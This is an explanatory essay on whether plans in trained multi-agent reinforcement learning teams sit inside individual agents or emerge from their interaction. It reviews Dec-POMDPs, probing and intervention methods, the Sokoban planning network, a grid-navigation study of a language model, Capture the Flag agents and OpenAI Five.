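# Where the plan is in a trained multi-agent system: in its members or in their interaction

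## What a trained team of agents is, and two accounts of how it plans

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, programs that observe an environment and act on it, learn by trial and error to work in the same environment. In the cooperative case, they all receive the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) lists warehouse robots, logistics and aerial delivery among the applications. A trained team can carry out a task that takes many steps and several agents, and its behaviour often looks planned from outside. For example, one robot clears an aisle that another will need later. There may be a plan inside one of the robots, some internal record of where the work is heading and how to get there. Or there may be no plan in any single robot, and the order in the team's behaviour may come from how the robots react to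 one another.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. As the agent acts, the environment returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights. When one observation does not tell the agent enough, the network needs a memory. A recurrent network carries a vector of activations from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation, so the vector comes to summarise the history so far. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations keep changing during every episode. These activations, including the carried vector, are the agent's internal state. If an agent works out a plan while it acts, the plan must be somewhere in this internal state.

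### The standard model of a cooperative team

The usual mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that no member necessarily sees the whole situation, and "decentralised" means that each member acts on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) motivates the model with two robots pushing a box. Exchanging messages takes time away from pushing, so between messages each robot has to use its own sensors to decide what to do.

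A smaller task, the decentralised tiger problem, shows all the parts. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. At each step, an agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Under the rules in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014), a listening agent hears the tiger on the wrong side 15% of the time and cannot tell whether its partner has just opened a door. The team earns 20 if both open the treasure door and 9 if one opens it while the other listens, according to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014). *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) gives a reward formula for any number of agents. With two agents, the team loses 101 if one opens the tiger's door while the other listens, but only 50 if both open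 it.

| Component of a Dec-POMDP | What it is | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The members of the team | Two |
| States | The situations the environment can be in, with starting probabilities | Tiger left or tiger right, at even odds |
| Actions | Each member's options; one choice from every member makes a joint action | Open left, open right, listen |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | The tiger stays put while both listen; opening a door resets it to a random side |
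| Reward function | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | 20 for two right openings, −2 for a step in which both listen, and so on |
| Observations | What each member can perceive | Tiger heard left, tiger heard right |
| Observation function | The probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state | Each member hears the correct side with probability 0.85 if both listen; otherwise it hears noise |
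| Horizon and discount factor | How many steps there are, and how much less a later reward counts | Three steps, say, with no discount |

A member's local history is everything it has observed and done since the episode began, and its local policy maps local histories to actions. The joint policy is simply the set of these local policies. With $\mathbf{h}$ for all the local histories together and $\mathbf{a}$ for the joint action, it has the form

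$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

The restriction is in the last term, where member $i$'s choice depends on $h_i$ and on nothing that only its teammates have seen. Suppose each agent in the tiger problem listens twice, and one of them hears the tiger on the left both times. By Bayes' rule, that agent can be 97% sure the tiger is on the left, but there is only a 70% chance that its partner also heard it there twice. The partner may have heard it once on each side and have no idea which door to open.

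Good joint policies are hard to find. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with only two agents. This rules out any polynomial-time algorithm, and solving the problem probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Training by trial and error produces policies that are less than optimal.

### How training puts a team together

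Most teams learn with more information than they have when they act. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the term formally, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is present during learning and absent when the agents act. A common form uses a centralised critic, an extra network that receives the histories of all members and estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The algorithm uses these estimates to correct each member's policy. Another form, the value decomposition network, gives each member a network that scores that member's actions, and trains the networks so that the sum of their scores predicts the team's return. After training, each member takes its own highest-scoring action.

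During training, a centralised critic receives information about the whole team, but it chooses no actions and is removed once training ends. The running team's plan therefore can't be in the critic, and whatever the critic encoded can affect the team only through the weights it helped to shape.

Members often share weights as well, so one network serves as the policy for all of them. The copies can still act differently because they receive different histories, and designers sometimes add an index number to each member's input to help them specialise. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that one can regard weight sharing as a form of communication. This is a fair description of training, but it is misleading for an episode, because the copies have separate internal states and sharing weights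 does not by itself send information from one to another.

Real communication needs a channel, and agents can learn what to send through it. Amato describes two methods for learning this, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each agent's network takes in the message from the previous step along with the agent's own observation and memory, and produces an action and a new message. In one of the methods, differentiable inter-agent learning, messages are continuous numbers during training, so the error signal can flow back from the receiver to the sender, which learns from it what would have been useful to send. During execution the messages are discrete.

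If messages are free, instant and noiseless, the agents lose nothing by sharing every observation at every step, and the team then has the information of a single agent with many bodies. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, point out that the environment can be the same in this case as when the agents cannot communicate. The histories differ, and therefore so do the possible policies. Their own model covers intermediate cases, in which members can share what they have seen only at some times, depending on where they are and what they do.

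Agents that have no communication channel can still get information from each other by watching each other move. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained pursuers that could not send messages to catch a faster evader, and estimated that they exchanged up to 0.375 bits per step on average through their movements alone. The figure rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader and had to coordinate more closely. This is evidence that information passes between members, but it does not show whether the exchange computes anything that should be called a plan.

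### Two accounts, and four places for a plan

There are two accounts to compare.

*The individual account:* at least one member represents the goal and the plan that explain the team's long-horizon behaviour.

*The distributed account:* the interaction of the members computes the plan, and no member represents it.

Roughly, a member represents a goal if its internal state carries information about an outcome, guides its actions because it carries that information, and can be wrong. Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences several steps ahead. Testing for either would require sharper criteria, but these rough definitions are enough to show that both accounts can be false, although they cannot both be true.

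Every member of a team may hold the same plan. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, assume something close to this. A planner computes the joint policy in advance, and during execution each agent knows its own history and the whole joint policy, including its teammates' parts. If what each agent has stored counts as a plan, the individual account is true of every member of this team.

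One leader may instead hold the plan, and some designs allow for this. In COPA, a system that Amato describes, a coach sees the full state and sends each agent a message every few steps. In feudal multi-agent hierarchies, a manager picks subgoals and hands them to workers. The individual account is the natural guess for such systems, but the architecture only makes a leader possible, since a coach could react to each moment without looking ahead. A leader can also broadcast its plan to other agents, which then hold it too, so the plan's location may change within an episode.

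Members may instead hold different pieces of the plan. Suppose one robot represents "box at the door" and another represents "door open", but neither represents the delivery that the two make possible. The individual account is then false, and whether the distributed account is true depends on how the pieces came to fit together. If the robots settle who does what as they go, through messages or by watching each other, their interaction computes the plan. If training fixed the division of labour, the robots are following a convention and their interaction has nothing left to compute. Grupen found a similar division in a game of capture the flag, using policies built to pass their decisions through a layer of readable concepts, such as the position of a flag. Overwriting these concepts hurt one red agent only when they concerned a blue attacker and the red team's own flag, which marked it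 as a defender. Its teammate depended on the concepts for both opponents and both flags, and Grupen identified it as the attacker. This is good evidence that the agents had different roles, but it does not show whether either agent looked ahead.

Finally, it may be that no member holds any of the plan. The distributed account predicts this, but it is also true of a team that computes no plan while it acts. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a policy for the tiger problem in which each agent listens twice and then opens the more promising door, or picks one at random if its two reports conflict. This policy fits in a table with seven rows: one for the empty history, two for the histories after one sound and four for those after two. The table has both agents open a door on the third step, so their timing looks jointly planned even though neither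 can observe the other. No row contains information about the treasure, and no agent compares possible futures, so any planning took place before the episode started.

### Two confusions

Neural network researchers call a representation "distributed" when a network encodes something in a pattern over many units and no single unit stands for it. This sense of the word is unrelated to the distributed account of a team. If one robot's network encodes the team's destination across two hundred units, all of those units belong to that robot, so the individual account holds for the goal. The question about teams is whether the plan appears only when one combines the internal states of different members, each with its own local history.

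The other confusion concerns reward. Oliehoek and colleagues write that "the reward model defines the agents' goal or task". This correctly describes the problem the designer has set, but it does not imply that a trained agent represents the goal. In the policy-gradient algorithms Amato describes, each step adds a member's action and observation to its history. Training uses the reward to change the weights, but the policy never takes the reward as an input. A trained agent may well contain a representation of what used to earn reward, because having one is often a good way to earn it, but only an examination of the agent's internal state can support the claim that it does.

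In a value decomposition network, each member keeps its scores after training, but even these are weaker evidence than they seem, because training constrains only the sum of the members' scores. As Amato notes, one member's score need not estimate any particular return, so a high score does not by itself show that the member predicts success.

### What depends on the answer

Someone who oversees a team would like to inspect one agent and learn what the team is about to do. If one leader holds the plan, the overseer has to inspect that leader, because a worker's internal state may show only the current subgoal. If every member holds the whole plan, the overseer can inspect any of them. If each member holds a piece, the overseer learns only that piece. If the plan exists only in the interaction, a complete and accurate reading of one agent can still leave out what the team is about to do.

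Replacing a leader can redirect a whole team, but replacing one of many workers that share a plan may change little, since the others still have it. Where the members follow a fixed convention, a competent newcomer that learned a different one can ruin the team's performance even if no agent's goal has changed. In the tiger problem, a newcomer that listens three times before opening a door is enough to do this.

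Poupart and colleagues separate the study of single agents from team-level questions, such as which members form a group and what their learned messages mean. They call interpretability in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning "anecdotal" so far, which means nobody has checked where the plan is in most trained teams.

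## What counts as a goal or a plan inside one network

According to the individual account, at least one member of the team holds the goal and the plan. Checking this requires a test that works on a single network. Researchers have developed such tests mostly on agents that act alone, and the network they understand best plays a box-pushing puzzle.

### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed criteria for saying that a language network represents something, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses them. A pattern of activations must carry information about some property (the information criterion), the system must use that information to perform its task (the use criterion), and the pattern must be able to misrepresent that property.

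A delivery robot's internal state might contain one pattern when the parcel is for the north door and another when it is for the south door. The pattern carries information if someone who knew it could guess the door better than chance. The robot uses that information if it turns north because of the pattern, so that switching only the pattern would make it turn south. The pattern can be wrong if the parcel's destination changes but the robot doesn't detect the change and still drives to the north door.

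The error condition is disputed. Harding defends it on the grounds that representation should explain why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* rejects it on the grounds that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation can do without it. The condition is still useful in experiments, because a robot's behaviour can show whether its internal state or the facts are guiding it only when the two differ, as they do when the state is mistaken.

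Teleological theories in philosophy offer an older explanation of how an internal state can be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they hold that a representation's content depends partly on the function of the systems that produce or use it, in the sense that secreting melatonin is the pineal gland's function. Anything with a function can fail to perform it, and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the explanation of error among the theories' advantages. He also calls them controversial, since they make the content of present thoughts depend on the organism's history. In a trained network, training would have to take the place of that history. The robot's pattern would be about the north door because training strengthened it when it led to deliveries there. This is only an analogy,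 and the tests below don't need it, because they examine the network as it is now.

A goal representation is wrong when the agent acts on it even though it specifies an outcome that the task does not reward, or a place where the outcome can't happen. Unlike a belief, it is not wrong just because the world doesn't match it yet.

### What can pass for a goal

A value estimate predicts future reward and may guide action, but it does not specify an outcome. If a robot receives the same reward for delivering to either of two doors, its value estimate can stay the same when the destination changes, but a representation of the destination has to change.

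A habit connects a situation to an action without reference to the action's outcome. The agents in the tiger problem that listen twice and then open a door have such a habit. To expose a habit, an experimenter can change the outcome, let the agent observe the change, and watch what it does before any further training. Watching an agent approach something valuable is a weak test. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite Heyes and Dickinson, who argued that an animal's approach to food is not inherently intentional and that only strict laboratory conditions can establish whether it is.

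A network may also contain information about the goal without using it. If a door is in the robot's camera image, the early layers of the robot's network will contain the door's position whether or not anything later depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, warns that activations can contain "leftover" information that no later computation uses.

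Some goals are supplied to the network as input. For example, a designer may append target coordinates to every observation, or a manager may send a subgoal to a worker. If the network keeps an internal copy of the goal and uses it to choose actions, it does represent the goal. But decoding that copy shows little more than that the network received the input. It is no evidence that the agent formed the goal itself.

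### From a probe to an intervention

Experimenters usually begin by running the trained agent for many episodes and recording its activations. They label each recording with the property they are looking for and train a small model, the probe, to predict the label. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

where $g$ is the vector of activations and $w_k$ is a vector that the probe learns. The answer with the highest score is the prediction, and the experimenters check it on episodes that they kept out of the probe's training.

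Labels for training a probe are easy to get for facts about the environment, but not for goals. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probing does not obviously extend to goals unless one already has independent information about what they are. For plans, researchers can wait until the episode ends and label each moment with what the agent went on to do. But a probe that predicts these labels well may show only that the agent is predictable. Even without a plan, an agent that always walks to the end of a corridor is easy to predict twenty steps ahead, and its next action must appear somewhere in its last layers.

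A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the network. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports, researchers often take a low score to mean that the information is absent, but the probe may simply be too weak to extract it. A powerful probe has the opposite problem, since it may work out the answer for itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that in terms of information there is no difference between reading an answer and learning to compute it. If a network computes its state $h$ from an input $x$, then for any property $Y$

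$$I(Y;h)\le I(Y;x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A network can't add information about the property to what it received. It can only put the information into a form that is easier to use.

The experimenters therefore train the same simple probe on the agent's raw observations for comparison. If the probe fails on the observations but succeeds on the activations, the network must have computed something that the probe cannot. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a stricter version that measures only the usable information a representation adds to a baseline. For an agent with memory, the baseline should include past observations as well as the current one. Otherwise, the probe may beat the baseline only because the activations store past observations. This problem is easy to overlook in a team whose members each see only part of the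 scene.

Even a large gain over the baseline leaves open whether the network uses what the probe found. To test that, the experimenters leave the observation alone and edit the activations, usually by adding the probe's own vector:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

If adding the vector for $k$ to the network's activations makes the agent later go left at the place where $k$ stands for "will go left here", the network probably uses that information. Adding a random vector of similar length serves as a control, because a large enough change in any direction can alter behaviour. It also helps to edit something that matters only several steps later, because an edit that changes the next action may have acted directly on the output and bypassed any plan.

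Failed interventions are harder to interpret because they have several possible explanations. The probe may have found a feature that only correlates with the real cause, the network may hold other copies of the information that outweigh the edit, or the edit may have been too small.

### Planning in the Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) treat an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's state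 and if editing that state to encode a different plan changes the actions to match. Search requires generating several candidate plans, evaluating each, and choosing the best. If planning means comparing consequences several steps ahead, finding a stored plan is not enough to show it, and we also need to know how much of this comparison the network does.

In Sokoban, an agent on a small grid pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may become unsolvable. A solution can take dozens of moves, and a greedy first push can make it impossible.

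In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network on this game without giving it an explicit model of the rules. The network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), holds its activations in grids that match the board and updates them over several "ticks" before each move. Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that it plans: it learned efficiently, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues put this last gain at 4.7% for six extra steps, while *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for ten. The gain suggests that the network computes something useful in the extra time, but rules of thumb that take a while to settle could produce it too.

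Bush and colleagues looked inside such a network, with three layers and three ticks per move. They defined two properties for every square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property has a fifth possible value, "never". The simplest probes read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for a square, so they had 160 weights. After training on 3,000 episodes, they were tested on 1,000 others and did far better than the same kind of probe reading the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped them, although it helped the raw-board probes a good deal. The network had evidently stored, at each square, what the agent was going to do there.

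They then held the agent still for five moves at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of later behaviour improved over these ticks while the board stayed the same, so the improvement came from computation, not new observations. When they drew the predictions as arrows, they found examples in which the network first traced a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. These examples are the evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they only illustrate this and do not measure it. They also show that a plan in the network can be wrong for a few ticks.

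For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases and push the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar length had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. In the first layer, the box edit worked in only 56.2% of cases and random vectors in 31.5%, so a fair part of that effect may come from disturbance alone.

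The designed levels were simple, and Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. Their 2024 study used difficult standard levels and about 24,000 separate interventions. They also adjusted the size of each edit. Where $h$ is the state and $p$ the probe's vector, they made the smallest change that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

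| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1 score, %) | Interventions that changed behaviour as intended, average (%) | Same, best of the alternatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent's next direction from each square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The best-case column counts an intervention as successful if any alternative worked. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but it was almost useless for steering. Steering with the agent's direction worked well on the designed levels but had only a mild effect on these harder ones. These interventions clearly support only one representation that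 guides the network's play, the one for box pushes, whereas prediction alone would have suggested at least three. The representation for box pushes predicts over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happen.

Edits to the network's plan tended to fail when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When the experimenters stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, which would not happen if the plan were a fixed list of moves.

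The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the box probe scored 51% and then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 68% and 0.60 points at matched moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The most natural explanation is that training favoured circling because it gives the agent time to develop an unfinished plan.

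### How the paths grow

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the mechanism, no longer needing probes to do so. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that covers the board. They identified 59 as "path channels", which become active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Deleting what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore mattered more even when the number of channels was equal.

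Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two to the right. The network starts by activating path channels next to the box and next to the target. Its convolution kernels, small grids of weights applied identically at every square, then extend these stubs step by step, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue. Walls add negative activation, which the same kernels carry back along a path until a bad stretch disappears and another route can replace it. If down-then-right and right-then-down are both open, both paths start to form. Where they require different next pushes, the channels for those directions inhibit each other, and a slightly stronger path soon suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right"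 channels in a level like this, both paths stayed active.

This is hard to dismiss as an observer reading a plan into a few good moves. The kernels encode where a push will take a box, which is part of what a model of the game would contain. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starts. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

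Whether it amounts to search is less clear. In 2024 the group reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, and they could not find a value for each plan in its state. The later work did find competing paths, but short ones usually win because they connect first. Although the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, activation along a path does not weaken as the path gets longer. The group used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The network computes where pushes lead, drops routes that fail and settles on one that remains. That meets a modest standard for comparing consequences, but the network does not compare complete plans by their value.

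Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by optimising internally. The evidence for a plan is much stronger than the evidence for a separate goal. The network observes the targets' positions directly, and editing its state along the "next target" direction had little effect. If the network represents a goal, it is probably as the end of the path, which specifies an outcome, affects the pushes that lead there, and can lie on a route that turns out to be blocked.

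DRC is also unusually easy to interpret because its activations are laid out like the board. Many agents instead keep their memory in a single vector with no such layout. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied one of these, a recurrent agent that forages in a world of 96 by 96 squares and sees only its surroundings. They could decode from its state where it would be 50 to 100 steps later. They regard this as a strong sign of planning, and note that behaviour alone could hardly distinguish a planned route from a simple heuristic. But the agent shuttles between food patches that it remembers, and it had extra training to keep track of its own position. Both would make its future position easier to decode, so without an intervention the result is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban findings.

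### Behaviour and internal maps in a language model

Some measures of goal-directedness need no access to the network. MacDermott and colleagues, whose definition Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, define an agent as directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random. But a clumsy mouse may score low however much it wants the cheese. Everitt and colleagues therefore estimate an agent's abilities in controlled tests, then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

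Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and more crowded, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, did not significantly change accuracy. An agent pursuing the goal with limited ability would behave this way.

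The goal in the prompt was apparently not the only influence on the model's moves. When the grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this comes from an association learned in training, since keys usually matter in games.

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason about its move. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe labelled 39.1% of cells correctly and a small neural network 75.7%. The decoded position of the goal was blurred but usually within two squares of the true one. On the decoded map, 82.5% of the moves made sense. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one, as expected if the model was acting on a mistaken map.

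This is a good design for the error condition because it tests cases where state and fact disagree. The number is harder to judge. An agent has only four moves, and often two are equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by luck. The moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, averaging about 87% across grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing a blurred position onto a single square. More moves fitted when they allowed several candidate positions, but allowing more answers makes agreement easier anyway.

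They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once. Using activations from before reasoning, its best version got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here because moves on a grid often repeat, so a decoder that guessed five steps in the same direction would also beat it. Activations from after reasoning predicted the next move much better (66.5% against 41.5%) but the longer sequences slightly worse.

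The interventions mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced activations in all layers together, at either the text of the grid or the last position before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is close to showing the model another grid. The study therefore supports the information condition, gives suggestive evidence on the error condition, and leaves the use condition largely open, whereas all three have support in Sokoban.

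### Whether goals are in the eye of the observer

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that any such test can show a goal to be a fact about the system itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They then argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, which they call a reference frame.

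Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on the frame of reference because it requires four properties that each depend on the frame: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs. A person using a stick can be one system or a person plus a tool, and a learning program may include its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Which part counts as the source of an action depends on the variables in the causal model, and in some cases one reasonable set of variables reveals an agent and another does not. Any system with outputs behaves as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, so calling only some goals meaningful requires a further principle. A fixed policy can be said to adapt, because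 it responds to its inputs, or not to adapt, because it always gives the same response to the same input.

The premise about goals rests on the fact that many goals fit the same behaviour equally well. A causal test answers much of it, because intervening supplies evidence that behaviour alone doesn't. The broken thermostat stores no target that one could change to make it regulate the room to another temperature. A working thermostat does, and by the three conditions above it arguably represents a goal, though one supplied from outside. It still doesn't plan, because it doesn't compare possible futures. Once an experimenter has chosen the variables and made a prediction, they can't control the result. For example, the probe for the next box in Sokoban looked like a good candidate because it predicted well, but it failed when used for steering.

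Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a network, because the same goal may take very different forms in different networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is a problem for any universal goal detector. It is less of a problem for a probe trained on the activations of the network being studied, though members with different weights may each need their own probe.

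It is hard to settle how specifically to describe a network's goal. The mouse's goal could be this cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. An experimenter can separate two of these descriptions by building a case where they predict different behaviour, but there are always finer descriptions left to test. The Sokoban interventions show that the agent acts on a stored path for a box, but they don't settle whether the path's purpose is best described as "box on this target", "level solved" or something else.

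Causal tests also cannot settle where to draw the boundary of the system, and for a team this choice matters most. In the tiger problem, the boundary can enclose one agent, with its partner as part of the environment, or both agents, as one system with two local histories. Editing the same activations causes the same change in behaviour under either choice. But if the edit works only when it changes both agents at once, the plan is inside the system when the boundary encloses both, while neither agent may have it when the boundary encloses only one.

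## Goals and plans found inside members of trained teams

The agents in the Sokoban and grid-world studies acted alone. A team member also observes its teammates, so its network may carry information about the team's future either because the member is working towards that future or because it can see that others are. The individual account requires the first explanation. Three studies from 2018 and 2019, years before the Sokoban interventions, used probes to examine the networks of trained team members, and a 2026 pilot also tried to steer a member.

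### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A tagged player is sent back to base and drops the flag if carrying it. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play the game two against two in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Each agent saw only its own 84-by-84-pixel first-person view and had no channel for messages.

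Thirty different agents trained together, with players for each game drawn from this population and new maps generated at random, so an agent couldn't rely on one familiar partner or route. In a tournament on new maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

The network has a fast recurrent part, which updates at every step, and a slow one, which updates every several steps and predicts how the fast part's state will develop. Training penalises the fast part for departing from this prediction. Jaderberg and colleagues chose this structure to promote planning and the use of memory, but it does not guarantee that the network plans.

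To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag or saw its teammate recently. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, and trained linear probes on 4.5 million game situations to answer them. For example, a probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained in a simpler way. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50%.

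The agents' states encoded the past particularly well. The questions about the future concern only the next 20 frames, which is at most 1.3 seconds because the agents act 15 times a second. An agent that will be in the opponents' base a second from now is probably already at the entrance, so its position and direction of movement are enough to answer the question.

The result most relevant to teamwork is a single unit that was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. A single threshold on the unit's activation was enough to identify when this was happening, with more than 97% accuracy over 100 games. A member that plans around its teammate would need this information, but the agent could easily get it from its inputs. The game displays the status of the flags on the screen. When Jaderberg and colleagues checked which pixels affected a similar unit, one for an opponent holding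 the flag, it was sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag and then, once the flag was back, to the on-screen display. The network also receives its own previous reward as an input, which can include points for a teammate picking up the flag. The unit may therefore only record what was just on the screen or in the reward. Whether it affects play is untested, because nobody edited it to see if the agent would play differently.

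The agents' behaviour also gives some evidence of cooperation. In a version of the game without opponents, which the agents had not trained on, pairs of the full agent collected 37 flags per match, while pairs trained without the slow part collected 23. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the full agents had learned to coordinate as they explored the maze. The slow part evidently helps, but the test compares two whole designs, and the full agents could also have collected more flags because each navigated better on its own.

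### OpenAI Five and the next ninety seconds

Evidence about a longer time horizon comes from OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight across a map and destroy each other's towers until one team destroys the main building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for each hero.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 team described in Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses a copy of the same network to control each of its five heroes. The copies have the same weights but separate recurrent states. Because Dota 2 shares vision across a team, their inputs, about 16,000 values at each step, are "nearly identical". They differ in a few features, such as each unit's distance from the hero, and in a signal for which hero the copy controls.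 Each copy therefore has most of the information it needs to work out what the whole team should do, and all five could arrive at the same plan without communicating. If there is a team in which every member holds the plan, it probably looks like this one. Because the members share so much information, OpenAI Five is a poor place to look for a plan that no member could hold alone.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small neural networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from a hero's recurrent state. The events included reaching a region of the map, destroying an enemy tower and losing one of the team's own buildings. Berner and colleagues add that the decoders for enemy buildings sent no error signal back into the agent, so training those decoders could not have put the information into the agent's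 state.

A decoder's target depends on how soon the event comes. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, the target is

$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\ x_t),\qquad \gamma=1-\tfrac{1}{900}$$

A step lasts 0.133 seconds, so the target is about 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away. The training data came in 34-second slices. For events beyond the end of a slice, the target was the decoder's own prediction at the boundary.

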